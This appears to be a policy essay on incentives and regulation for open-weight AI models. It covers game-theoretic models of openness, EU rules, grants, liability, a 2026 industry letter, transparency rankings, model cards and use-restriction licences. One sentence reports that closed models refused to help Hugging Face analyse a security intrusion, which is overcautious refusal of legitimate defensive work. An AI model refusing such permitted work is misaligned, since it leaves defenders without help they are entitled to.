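If *b* is the developer's agreed share of the revenue and *c* is the cost of running the model, the specialist's best choice is to improve its performance by

½*ω* × (1 − *b*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*)

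Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt. It also leaves the specialist with more of the revenue, because the developer cannot charge as much for a model that is partly free. With an even split and *c* at 0.01, the specialist adds 0.06 at an openness of 0.2, 0.19 at 0.5, and 0.50 if the model is fully open.

The developer's payoff is

(*εω* + *b*(1 − *ω*))*α*₁ − *α*₀*ω* − *cα*₁(1 − *ω*) − *p*

where it pays *p* only if *ω* is below *θ*. *α*₀ and *α*₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, and *ε* is the reputation the developer gains from openness. As the developer opens the model, it loses direct revenue and spends more on documentation and release, but it saves on running costs.

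The next table applies these formulas to a model with an initial performance of 1 and an *ε* of 0.1. The split stays even to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Threshold | Penalty | Payoff if nearly closed | Payoff if just open enough | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.24 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.24 | Opens the model |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.19 | −0.15 | Stays closed and pays |
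| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.15 | Releases nothing |

A stricter definition can therefore lead to less openness. With a penalty of 0.3, the developer opens the model to meet a threshold of 0.2. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.5, the developer closes the model again and the specialist stops improving it. Doubling the penalty doesn't help, because the developer then leaves the market.

Qiu and colleagues assume that the two players know the penalty when bargaining over the split. They find that regulation can benefit both players if the original model is weak. The developer of a weak model gives up few sales by opening it, the specialist can add a lot, and the penalty changes the bargain so that the developer gets a larger share. If the model is strong, regulation at best helps the specialist at the developer's expense. A regulator who wants more fine-tuning should therefore consider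 how well current models perform when setting the threshold, and revise it as models improve.

Under the EU's rules, unlike in the game, a developer cannot avoid *p* by opening a model with systemic risk, because the extra duties apply whether the model is open or closed. The law gives these developers no reason to publish, and the game suggests that they would need the largest reward to do so.

The game also has no rival developers, and it reduces openness to a single number, although a lab can publish its weights but not its data, or the reverse. Qiu and colleagues generally assume that more openness and better performance are good, and they acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. Their results can help a regulator increase openness but can't show how much openness is desirable.

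### Does the exemption give up safety information?

Developers of closed models must tell EU regulators, on request, how they tested their models and what they found. The EU exempts developers of open models from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, on the grounds that published weights, architecture and usage information already provide a high level of transparency.

That is true for some purposes. Anyone with the weights can run new tests, which would require the company's permission if the model were closed. But the weights don't reveal which tests the developer ran, or which failures it knowingly accepted. The Commission kept the duties about copyright and training content because weights reveal so little about either, and it could have kept the duty to document tests for the same reason.

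The EU's exemption for open models mainly waives paperwork. Article 53 requires developers of ordinary models to record how they tested them but does not prescribe particular safety tests, so a closed developer that did very little testing could comply by saying so. Open developers must still describe their models' limitations. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, for which missing records would do the most damage.

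However, whether a model falls in the systemic-risk group depends largely on the amount of computation used to train it, which is only a rough measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, and some will fall below the threshold. The Commission can add a smaller model to the group, but it would have to recognise the danger without seeing the developer's test records. A simple remedy would be to require open developers to publish their test results with the weights. This would be a small burden on developers who have already run tests, and it would inform downstream users as well as regulators.

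### Paying for models on condition of release

Governments can do more for openness by paying to train models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, which is much more than most developers publish. But the consortium was a public body with no paid service to protect, so it probably would have published these without a funding condition requiring it. The public computing time mattered because it made training the model possible.

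The European Commission attached a condition to the support it gave companies through its Large AI Grand Challenge. The four winners, announced in 2024, shared €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time. The Commission expected each winner either to release its model under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish its research findings. These terms were loose enough that a company could keep its weights private and publish a paper instead. A licence that allowed only non-commercial use would not qualify for the AI Act's exemption. One winner, the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, went beyond the terms in 2025 by publishing TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, under a licence that allows commercial use.

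The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2 in August 2025 to build fully open models for scientific research. Ai2 had already been publishing its models with their data and training code, so the money probably paid for larger models without changing how Ai2 released them.

The recipients published something useful in all three cases, but none shows that a grant persuaded a company to open a model it would otherwise have kept closed. Grants would have to be much larger to do that. A company that expects to earn $200 million from its lead over free models will not give up that lead for a $10 million grant. Governments get more for their money by supporting organisations that want to publish but cannot afford to train a large model.

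Conditions also become harder to enforce once training ends. Suppose a government gives a start-up $10 million of computing time, and the resulting model is good enough to earn $50 million if it stays closed. The start-up has already used the computing time and has a strong reason to delay publication or find a way out of the agreement. A funder can reduce this risk by holding back part of the funding until release, or by including a contract term that allows the funder to publish the weights itself.

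A release condition may also work against safety if a developer has to publish by a fixed date to get paid. The funder could require test results before the final payment and let the developer delay or withhold the weights if it finds a serious danger.

### Liability for what other people do with a model

Developers cannot monitor or stop misuse of a model once they have published its weights, so holding them liable for all later misuse would discourage even careful developers from releasing weights. A safe harbour could reduce this effect by limiting the liability of developers who follow certain safety practices.

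Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by publishing a model, and there is a 1% chance that someone will alter the model and do $1 billion of harm. Testing costs $1 million and halves the chance. The developer's expected results, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Legal rule | Publish without testing | Test and publish | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 5 | 4 | Publishes without testing |
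| Full liability | −5 | −1 | Keeps the model closed |
| Liability capped at $200 million for developers who test | −5 | 3 | Tests and publishes |

The safe harbour produces both openness and testing, but it leaves victims undercompensated. If the harm occurs, they lose $1 billion and can recover only $200 million. Their expected uncompensated loss is $4 million.

If users gain $20 million from the model, full liability would prevent a release that does more good than harm. If they gain nothing, it is better that the model stays closed, because the developer's $5 million gain does not cover the testing and the $5 million of expected harm. The best economic argument for some protection from liability is that full liability makes a developer pay for the harm, but a developer that gives its model away receives little of the benefit to users.

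A safe harbour also needs a clear standard for which tests qualify. If any test were enough, developers would choose the cheapest, and victims would lose their claims against developers who had done little more than produce a document. If only large companies could meet the standard, volunteers would still face full liability.

The EU's code of practice offers a weak version of this incentive. The European Commission lets developers show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and may count this in their favour when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to test their models. The code includes safety commitments for models with systemic risk, so these benefits could encourage the largest developers to improve their practices. But a smaller fine protects developers much less than a limit on victims' claims would.

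Governments could also make hosts liable. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. No host can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so many would probably have stopped offering Chinese models. Their customers could still have downloaded the weights and run them privately, with less oversight than a host provides. Liability for developers has a similar weakness, because it mostly affects companies with money and an address in the country and has little effect on anonymous groups that strip the safeguards from models.

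### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, American companies began to worry that their government would restrict open models directly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese labs. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials accused these labs of stealing American research through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

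On 24 July, companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 2 August, Willison had counted 235 signatories (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

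Anthropic did not sign. The Next Web reports that critics attributed this to its business of selling closed models, though many of the signatories also had money at stake. On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei gave one of the best arguments against banning legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models. Such a ban would do nothing to stop an attack, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. Amodei's main worry about Chinese AI is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights.

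### The dispute over dangerous models

The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about models that could help someone carry out a serious attack. The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders still need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix faults when a model is open. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a fault or break-in at one company could affect much of the economy, and outsiders might not be able to detect it. That month, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an intrusion, which supports the argument about defenders. The signatories also see economic benefits, because companies can use cheap models for simple tasks and avoid depending on one supplier.

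The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which has often become more secure because many people could inspect it. The comparison works well for faults that users want to fix, but poorly for a model's dangerous abilities, because a person who wants such an ability will not install a fix that removes it.

Amodei's strongest argument is that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas developing and distributing a defence could take years. Giving defenders more access would not close that gap. Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, wherever they come from. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the model's tendency to misbehave. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

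This proposal does not assume that open models are too dangerous, but mandatory testing could still lead to restrictions, because the government would presumably have to forbid publication of a model that failed if its developer could not fix it. Open models would also fail more often than closed ones with the same abilities if the test accounted for users removing safeguards. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which might make open models safer, and this would matter a great deal under such a rule.

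The answer probably differs by type of danger. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it within days, so wide access could help defenders at least as much as attackers. In biology, defenses take much longer. A government could publish separate results for each danger and allow the release of a model that is good at finding software flaws while blocking one that gives real help with a pandemic virus.

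Foreign developers limit what any national rule can achieve. If an American lab withholds a dangerous model and a Chinese lab publishes an equally capable one a few months later, the American rule has only delayed the danger. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from them. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and large-scale distillation to make it harder for Chinese labs to build such models. Those measures might lengthen the delay, but they would also make cooperation with China harder to negotiate.

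American courts might limit restrictions too. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech, and that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections in case they do.

### What Washington decided

The administration had already shown how quickly it could stop access to a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order could not have disabled copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

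The administration chose to do very little about open models. In a June executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary system for developers to work with the government before releasing advanced models, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Officials described the system to companies on 4 August. The government would review a model for 30 days before release, while the developer limited its employees' access and kept detailed logs. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the system covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release.

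The exclusion gives developers a small incentive to publish the weights of dangerous new models. A company could avoid a month's delay by doing so, even though it would then be unable to correct any problem the review might have found. The incentive is small because the review is voluntary and few companies would give away their best model to save a month. It would be much stronger if the government made the review mandatory and kept the exclusion.

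It is impossible to say how much the letter influenced this decision, because the executive order had already taken a light approach in June, before the letter, and some officials had long supported open models. The framework is also secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished and its coverage unclear.

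The decision did not rule out later restrictions. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the reviews to open models. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", but the government could still put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist. It had not done so by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the American response relied on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic open models. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was still asking lawmakers to protect access.

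A threat of restrictions that stays unresolved for months may encourage developers to show that they can manage the risks without new laws. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance three days after the letter, and the alliance published its incident-reporting proposal on the day of the White House meeting, though the break-in at Hugging Face and a large security conference could also explain that timing. But the threat also gives developers a reason to release their weights sooner, while that is still legal, because a later ban could not recall them. A government that wants developers to take time over testing could remove this reason by announcing in advance which dangerous abilities would lead to restrictions and promising not to restrict other models.

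## Reputation, public rankings and model documentation

Developers that hope to prevent new laws or attract customers, recruits or grants have a reason to look responsible. Concern about reputation can also influence volunteers whom regulators would struggle to reach. But it changes a developer's behaviour only if outsiders can see what the developer does, know who it is, and have something it wants.

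### When is a reputation worth protecting?

In the community member's decision rule, the expected penalty for skipping a safety practice is *qF*. If the penalty is a damaged reputation, *q* is itself a product:

*q* = *v* × *t* × *a*

Here *v* is the chance that someone notices, *t* is the chance that they can trace the behaviour to the developer, and *a* is the chance that people whose choices matter to the developer then act on it. *F* is what the developer loses if they do. With invented values, the expected loss might look like this:

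| | *v* | *t* | *a* | *F* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Small model maker | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $400 |
| Anonymous uploader | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $5 |

A large lab cannot hide who made its models, and journalists watch it closely, but many of its customers care more about quality and price. Someone who fine-tunes models under their own name might lose a job offer over a careless release, but hardly anyone checks. The volunteer in the earlier example would have been $700 worse off after running a safety test, so the $400 in the table would not persuade them to run one. An anonymous uploader can abandon an account and open another, though this is harder for someone whose pseudonym has thousands of followers.

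Publicity can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If an uploader's followers want models without safeguards, the uploader gains status by removing them well.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score large developers on how much they disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rates 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and monitoring afterwards. The score measures disclosure, so a company can earn many points by describing mediocre practices.

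Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct errors or disclose more, and the average score rose by about 10 points during this stage.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
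| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

xAI and Midjourney, new to the index in 2025, came last with 14 points each.

The drop in the average from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 test was harder. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying that its model generates text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The mix of companies also changed, and fewer of them wrote their own reports. Those that did scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could disclose information the researchers couldn't find.

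The rise from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret. The indicators were the same in both years, but the researchers relied on public information in 2023 and asked the companies directly in 2024.

Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour Meta tried to prevent. These examples are better evidence of a decline in transparency than the averages, but they don't show how large the decline was.

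### Do companies respond to rankings?

The strongest evidence that public rankings lead companies to disclose more comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This information appeared in reports written for the index, so the companies probably would not have published most of it then without the index team's request. Wan and colleagues also credit the 2025 edition with some new disclosures about how companies prevent the theft of model weights. Nobody has shown that the companies also trained or tested their models differently.

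The number of companies submitting reports fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. Nvidia and Microsoft, which signed the July 2026 letter in support of open weights, were among those that declined to take part. One company said its team was too busy. The researchers scored xAI and five other companies without their help but did not score Nvidia or Microsoft, so neither had to explain a low score.

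The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, a ranking mainly leads companies to improve enough to avoid the bottom.

IBM is an exception, possibly for commercial reasons. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may ask about training data and safety tests before it buys. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that mainly serve consumers. IBM advertises its models as a safer choice than ones trained on pirated data.

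*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary by Stanford's AI institute (HAI), attributes the differences in scores more to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency than to industry-wide incentives. But the results by type of customer suggest that companies may face different incentives. The evidence for this is weak, because only four of the companies are business-focused and one of them, Amazon, scored 39.

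A company can also look good in one ranking and bad in another. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models. Safety evaluations and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, made up 45% of the score. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results, in the same month that it tied for last in the Stanford index. The Stanford index gives much more weight to training data, computing power and use, about which xAI discloses very little. A company can advertise whichever result it prefers, and few customers will compare the methods.

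Ranking first on safety may mean little if the whole industry does poorly. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) describes a twice-yearly safety ranking in which Anthropic came first, although the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats. Being the best of a poor group may be enough to win customers. If so, the leader has little reason to improve until a rival catches up.

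### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

A public promise gives outsiders something definite to check. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who report faults.

The promises did not specify what would count as keeping them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore divided them into 30 indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

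Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%, but half of them make no models that generate images or audio and got the points automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers listed in the commitment.

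A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had committed to public reporting but had not otherwise agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Earning a point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

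The audit also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members are large firms that might have done the same work without a pledge. Researchers would need scores from before the promises, and scores for similar companies that made none, to test this. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public report, for example after six months, on what each company did and whether it would have done it anyway. Companies would have an interest in crediting the pledge, so someone else would still need to check their claims.

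### Are developers of open models more transparent?

The five companies in the Stanford index whose main model had open weights averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30, below the closed companies, and their models are much more widely used than those of IBM and AI21.

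Open developers also have a small built-in advantage. Publishing a model's weights satisfies one indicator and largely reveals the model's size and architecture, which are covered by others. A company that has already won goodwill by giving a model away may see no need to describe its data or tests, especially when a description of the data could help a copyright holder sue.

This is one reason labs often overstate how open their models are. Calling a release "open source" appeals to programmers and takes no effort, and few people check whether the release meets the definition. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, its AI chief talked about which models the company would "open-source", although the licence restricts large businesses and the announcement called the model "open-weight".

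None of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's comparison meets the Open Source Initiative's standard, but that doesn't mean all their developers made false claims. A developer that promises only open weights and publishes them has kept its word. The language is loose even in Mozilla's report, which is titled *The State of Open Source AI* but uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights unless otherwise stated. The ten-point definition printed with the comparison is the one for software rather than AI, and does not mention training data.

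Loose labels reduce the reward for developers that release more. Ai2 gets no reputational benefit from the extra work of publishing its data and code if users give the same credit to a company that publishes only weights. A company can disclose much more than weights. IBM earned every point in the index for describing its data and was the only company to release the code for training its model. The G7's four labels could make such differences easier to see, but only if developers and hosts use them accurately.

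### Almost every popular model has a card

For community developers, the main public record is the model card. Two sets of figures about these cards seem to contradict each other.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had what the paper calls safety-specific fields. But *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found 64,116 cards with sections about risk and concluded that about 85% of these sections contained no substantive information.

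| | Chae and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | January 2026 | July 2024 |
| Models covered | The 500 most downloaded | All 765,973 on the site |
| Question | Does the card contain a safety keyword? | Does the risk section describe any risk? |
| Result | Yes for 75.2% of models | Yes for 15% of risk sections |

The results differ mainly because the researchers studied different models and asked different questions. Many of the most popular models come from companies with staff to write documentation, while most other models come from people who may never expect anyone else to use them. Documentation can also match a keyword search while containing little detail. Chae and colleagues point out that safety sections often just warn that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail.

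Rao and colleagues showed how misleading keywords can be. They also began with a keyword search, which found the 64,116 cards. They then analysed the text and found that 52,983 of those cards still had the unfilled template that asks the developer to describe the risks. Only 9,668 described any risks, about 2% of all the cards on the site.

Many of the remaining sections were copies. Copying can be reasonable because a derivative model often inherits the original's faults. But fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards or add faults that the copied section won't cover. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections. Even these were mostly about technical faults and bias, with little on fraud and manipulation, which are common in reports of real harm.

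Between October 2022 and July 2024, the share of models with a model card rose from 43% to 60%, but a smaller proportion of those cards had unique risk sections. The number of cards grew about 14-fold, while the number with unique risk sections grew only about 8-fold.

Users are better off than the 2% figure suggests, because downloads are so concentrated that a typical download is of a model with some documentation. But a model's popularity does not seem to explain how good its documentation is. Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety content in its card. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while those for Qwen contained few, despite Qwen's popularity.

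### Does a better card attract more users?

If a good model card makes a model more popular, developers have a selfish reason to write one. Popular models do have better cards, but that may be because their developers have more staff. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) ran a better test by adding cards to models that other people had published.

Researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Each had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, which took about 40 minutes on average. The researchers added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

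The second group made it possible to account for changes that affected all the models. If, hypothetically, downloads rose by 30% for the models with new cards and by 10% for the others, the estimated effect of the cards would be the difference, 20 percentage points. Liang and colleagues describe the actual result as a moderate correlation between adding a card and an increase in downloads.

This design provides good evidence that a card can affect downloads, but the test was small and lasted only three weeks. Some users may also have switched from models in the comparison group to ones with new cards, which would have lowered the comparison group's downloads and exaggerated the cards' effect. If every model had a good card, much of the advantage might disappear.

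The experiment tested whole model cards, so it did not separate the effects of their sections. Users may have liked the instructions for running the model and ignored the section on its limits. If so, a developer could attract the same users without mentioning any risks. More downloads were evidently not enough reward for these developers to spend 40 minutes writing a card themselves, although some may not have known that a card would increase downloads.

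Some evidence suggests that people use risk information when it is clear. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built a tool that drafts a risk report from existing model cards and records of real incidents. They asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models for a task, using either these reports or ordinary model cards. With the reports, participants gave better reasons and chose more cautiously. However, they had been asked to read about the models, and many people download a model without doing so.

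### Cheap and costly signals

Automatic drafting makes a model card easier to write, but it also makes a detailed card weaker evidence that the developer was careful. In Liang and colleagues' data, about 85% of the environmental impact sections appeared to be filled in automatically by tools. The information may still be useful, but it does not show that the developer cares about the environment.

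Economists call an observable fact that indicates a hidden quality a signal. A signal separates careful developers from careless ones if

*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂

where *b* is the benefit of appearing careful, *c*₁ is what the signal costs a careful developer, and *c*₂ is what it costs a careless one. Suppose appearing careful is worth $1,000. A project that already has thorough tests can prove it for $20, while a project without them would have to spend $5,000 writing some. Only the first will do so. If the signal is a sentence promising to take safety seriously, it costs both projects almost nothing, and both will use it.

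The best evidence on this comes from npm, the main distribution site for JavaScript packages, where projects often display small badges on their front pages. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) studied 294,941 packages, 46% of which had badges. Some badges show the result of an automatic check, such as whether the latest version passes its tests or how much of the code the tests cover. Others only display a statement, such as "PRs welcome", which invites people to submit changes.

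Badges based on automatic checks were the more reliable signals. Projects with badges showing their test results or coverage tended to have more tests, and their outside contributors were more likely to include tests with their code. Projects also kept the outside code they relied on more up to date after adding a badge that showed whether it was current. But the improvements associated with badges did not always last.

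The badges may not have caused these improvements. Maintainers often add a badge when they start using the tool behind it, and the tool could improve the project even if nobody saw the badge. Still, Lamba, Trockman and colleagues (2020) found in *Heard It through the Gitvine* that npm projects' adoption of tools depends significantly on how observable the tools are, as well as on competition and contact with other users. This suggests that visibility has some effect of its own.

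Maintainers also seem to value badges more than contributors do. In Trockman and colleagues' survey, 88% of maintainers considered badges a sign of quality, compared with 53% of contributors. Most contributors said badges did not affect their decision to work on a project. Only 32 maintainers and 57 contributors replied, so these percentages are rough.

A model card, like the weaker badges, is mostly a set of statements. A developer could make it a more credible signal by publishing safety results along with the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. A careful developer would already have these, while a careless one would have to run the tests or risk being caught inventing the results. Few large companies do this, let alone volunteers. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities at release, but only 4 published tests of its risks, and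 only IBM let outsiders repeat them.

Such a signal would also be harder to maintain for a model than for a software package. An npm badge can update automatically whenever the code changes, because rerunning the tests takes little computing time. Testing a model takes more computing time and often human judgement, and a result for the original model is weak evidence about a fine-tuned derivative. Since developers can train on published questions, a reliable badge would require funding for new or secret questions and an independent tester.

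## Licences that forbid harmful uses

A use-restriction licence lets anyone download, change and sell a model without paying, provided they avoid the uses on a list. Developers can also warn against a use such as surveillance in a model card, but people who ignore that warning break no agreement. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses and mainly requires people to keep the licence text and notices. Use-restriction licences set conditions on what the user does with the model, while the terms of a reseller-fee licence depend on how much a company earns. Some licences combine the two approaches. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, forbade harmful uses and also required the very largest companies to ask for permission.

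### How the terms bind later users

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the older models in Google's open Gemma family, are a typical example. They forbid illegal uses and any use on a separate prohibited list. Anyone who passes the model on must put the same restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient, provide a copy of Google's terms and mark any files they changed. These requirements also apply to derivative models, including models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma.

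If a university fine-tunes Gemma on medical texts and a start-up builds an app on the result, the university must bind the start-up to Google's list of forbidden uses, and the start-up must bind its customers, even though neither the start-up nor its customers dealt with Google. Without this duty, anyone could avoid the restrictions by using a copy that someone else had released under a permissive licence.

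If someone breaks the terms, Google can end the licence, and the person must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, but it has no practical way to do this to a copy on someone else's offline computer, so it would have to sue. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) describes two possible claims, breach of contract and infringement of intellectual property.

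Normally only the rights owner or its agent can bring these claims, so a woman whose face appears in a fake nude image can't sue under the image model's licence. She may have other legal claims against the person who made the image. The threat of a lawsuit under the licence therefore depends on whether the developer is willing to spend its own money to protect strangers.

### From a proposal to a standard text

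Contractor and colleagues first circulated their proposal in 2020. At the time, a developer who worried about misuse could publish a model without conditions or hold it back, as OpenAI did when it first released only a small version of GPT-2. Companies had written ethical guidelines, but nobody could enforce them. Contractor and colleagues saw licensing as a middle course that needed no new law. They warned that it would work only if developers could detect violations and were prepared to go to court.

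BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids, among other things, breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. BigScience (2022) then adapted the text into the Open RAIL-M licence, which developers can use for any kind of model. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, "Open" means that people may use and redistribute the model freely within the restrictions, and "M" stands for model (RAIL Initiative, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*).

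Stable Diffusion, the image generator, came out in the same month under an adapted version of the licence. The licence spread as the model became popular, because everyone who published a fine-tuned model had to keep the restrictions. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, which covers a later version of Stable Diffusion, allows derivatives to have different terms as long as they include at least the same restrictions on use.

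Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 under its own licence, which included an acceptable-use policy. The licence also forbade using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models, a restriction that protected Meta from competitors rather than preventing harm to the public. Meta dropped that restriction in Llama 3.1.

### Why developers choose these licences

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with four people who had released AI projects under such licences. They said they wanted to share their work but worried about what others would do with it. BLOOM's developers had the same concern. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face, told Analytics India Magazine that they felt unable to use an open-source licence because of the model's potential uses.

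A licence can also protect a developer from blame. In a statement to Congress, Stability AI (2023) described Stable Diffusion as subject to its "ethical use license". In 2024, when an American agency asked whether open models could harm people's rights in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta replied that the Llama 2 policy prohibited specific high-risk uses. Both companies could cite their terms without showing that anyone had obeyed them.

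Ready-made licence text matters most to small teams. One interviewee said that writing a licence was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". To make the job easier, McDuff and others built an online generator that has ten standard clauses and lets developers add others from a list. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months.

Standard texts are easier for users too. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and found that almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts, but in different words. A company that combines three models may therefore need a lawyer to work out whether the three licences forbid the same things.

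### Who has a reason to obey?

Most users never wanted to do anything the licence forbids, so it doesn't change their behaviour. It can affect only people who would otherwise consider a forbidden use, and they comply if they think breaking the terms is wrong or if they have enough to lose by doing so.

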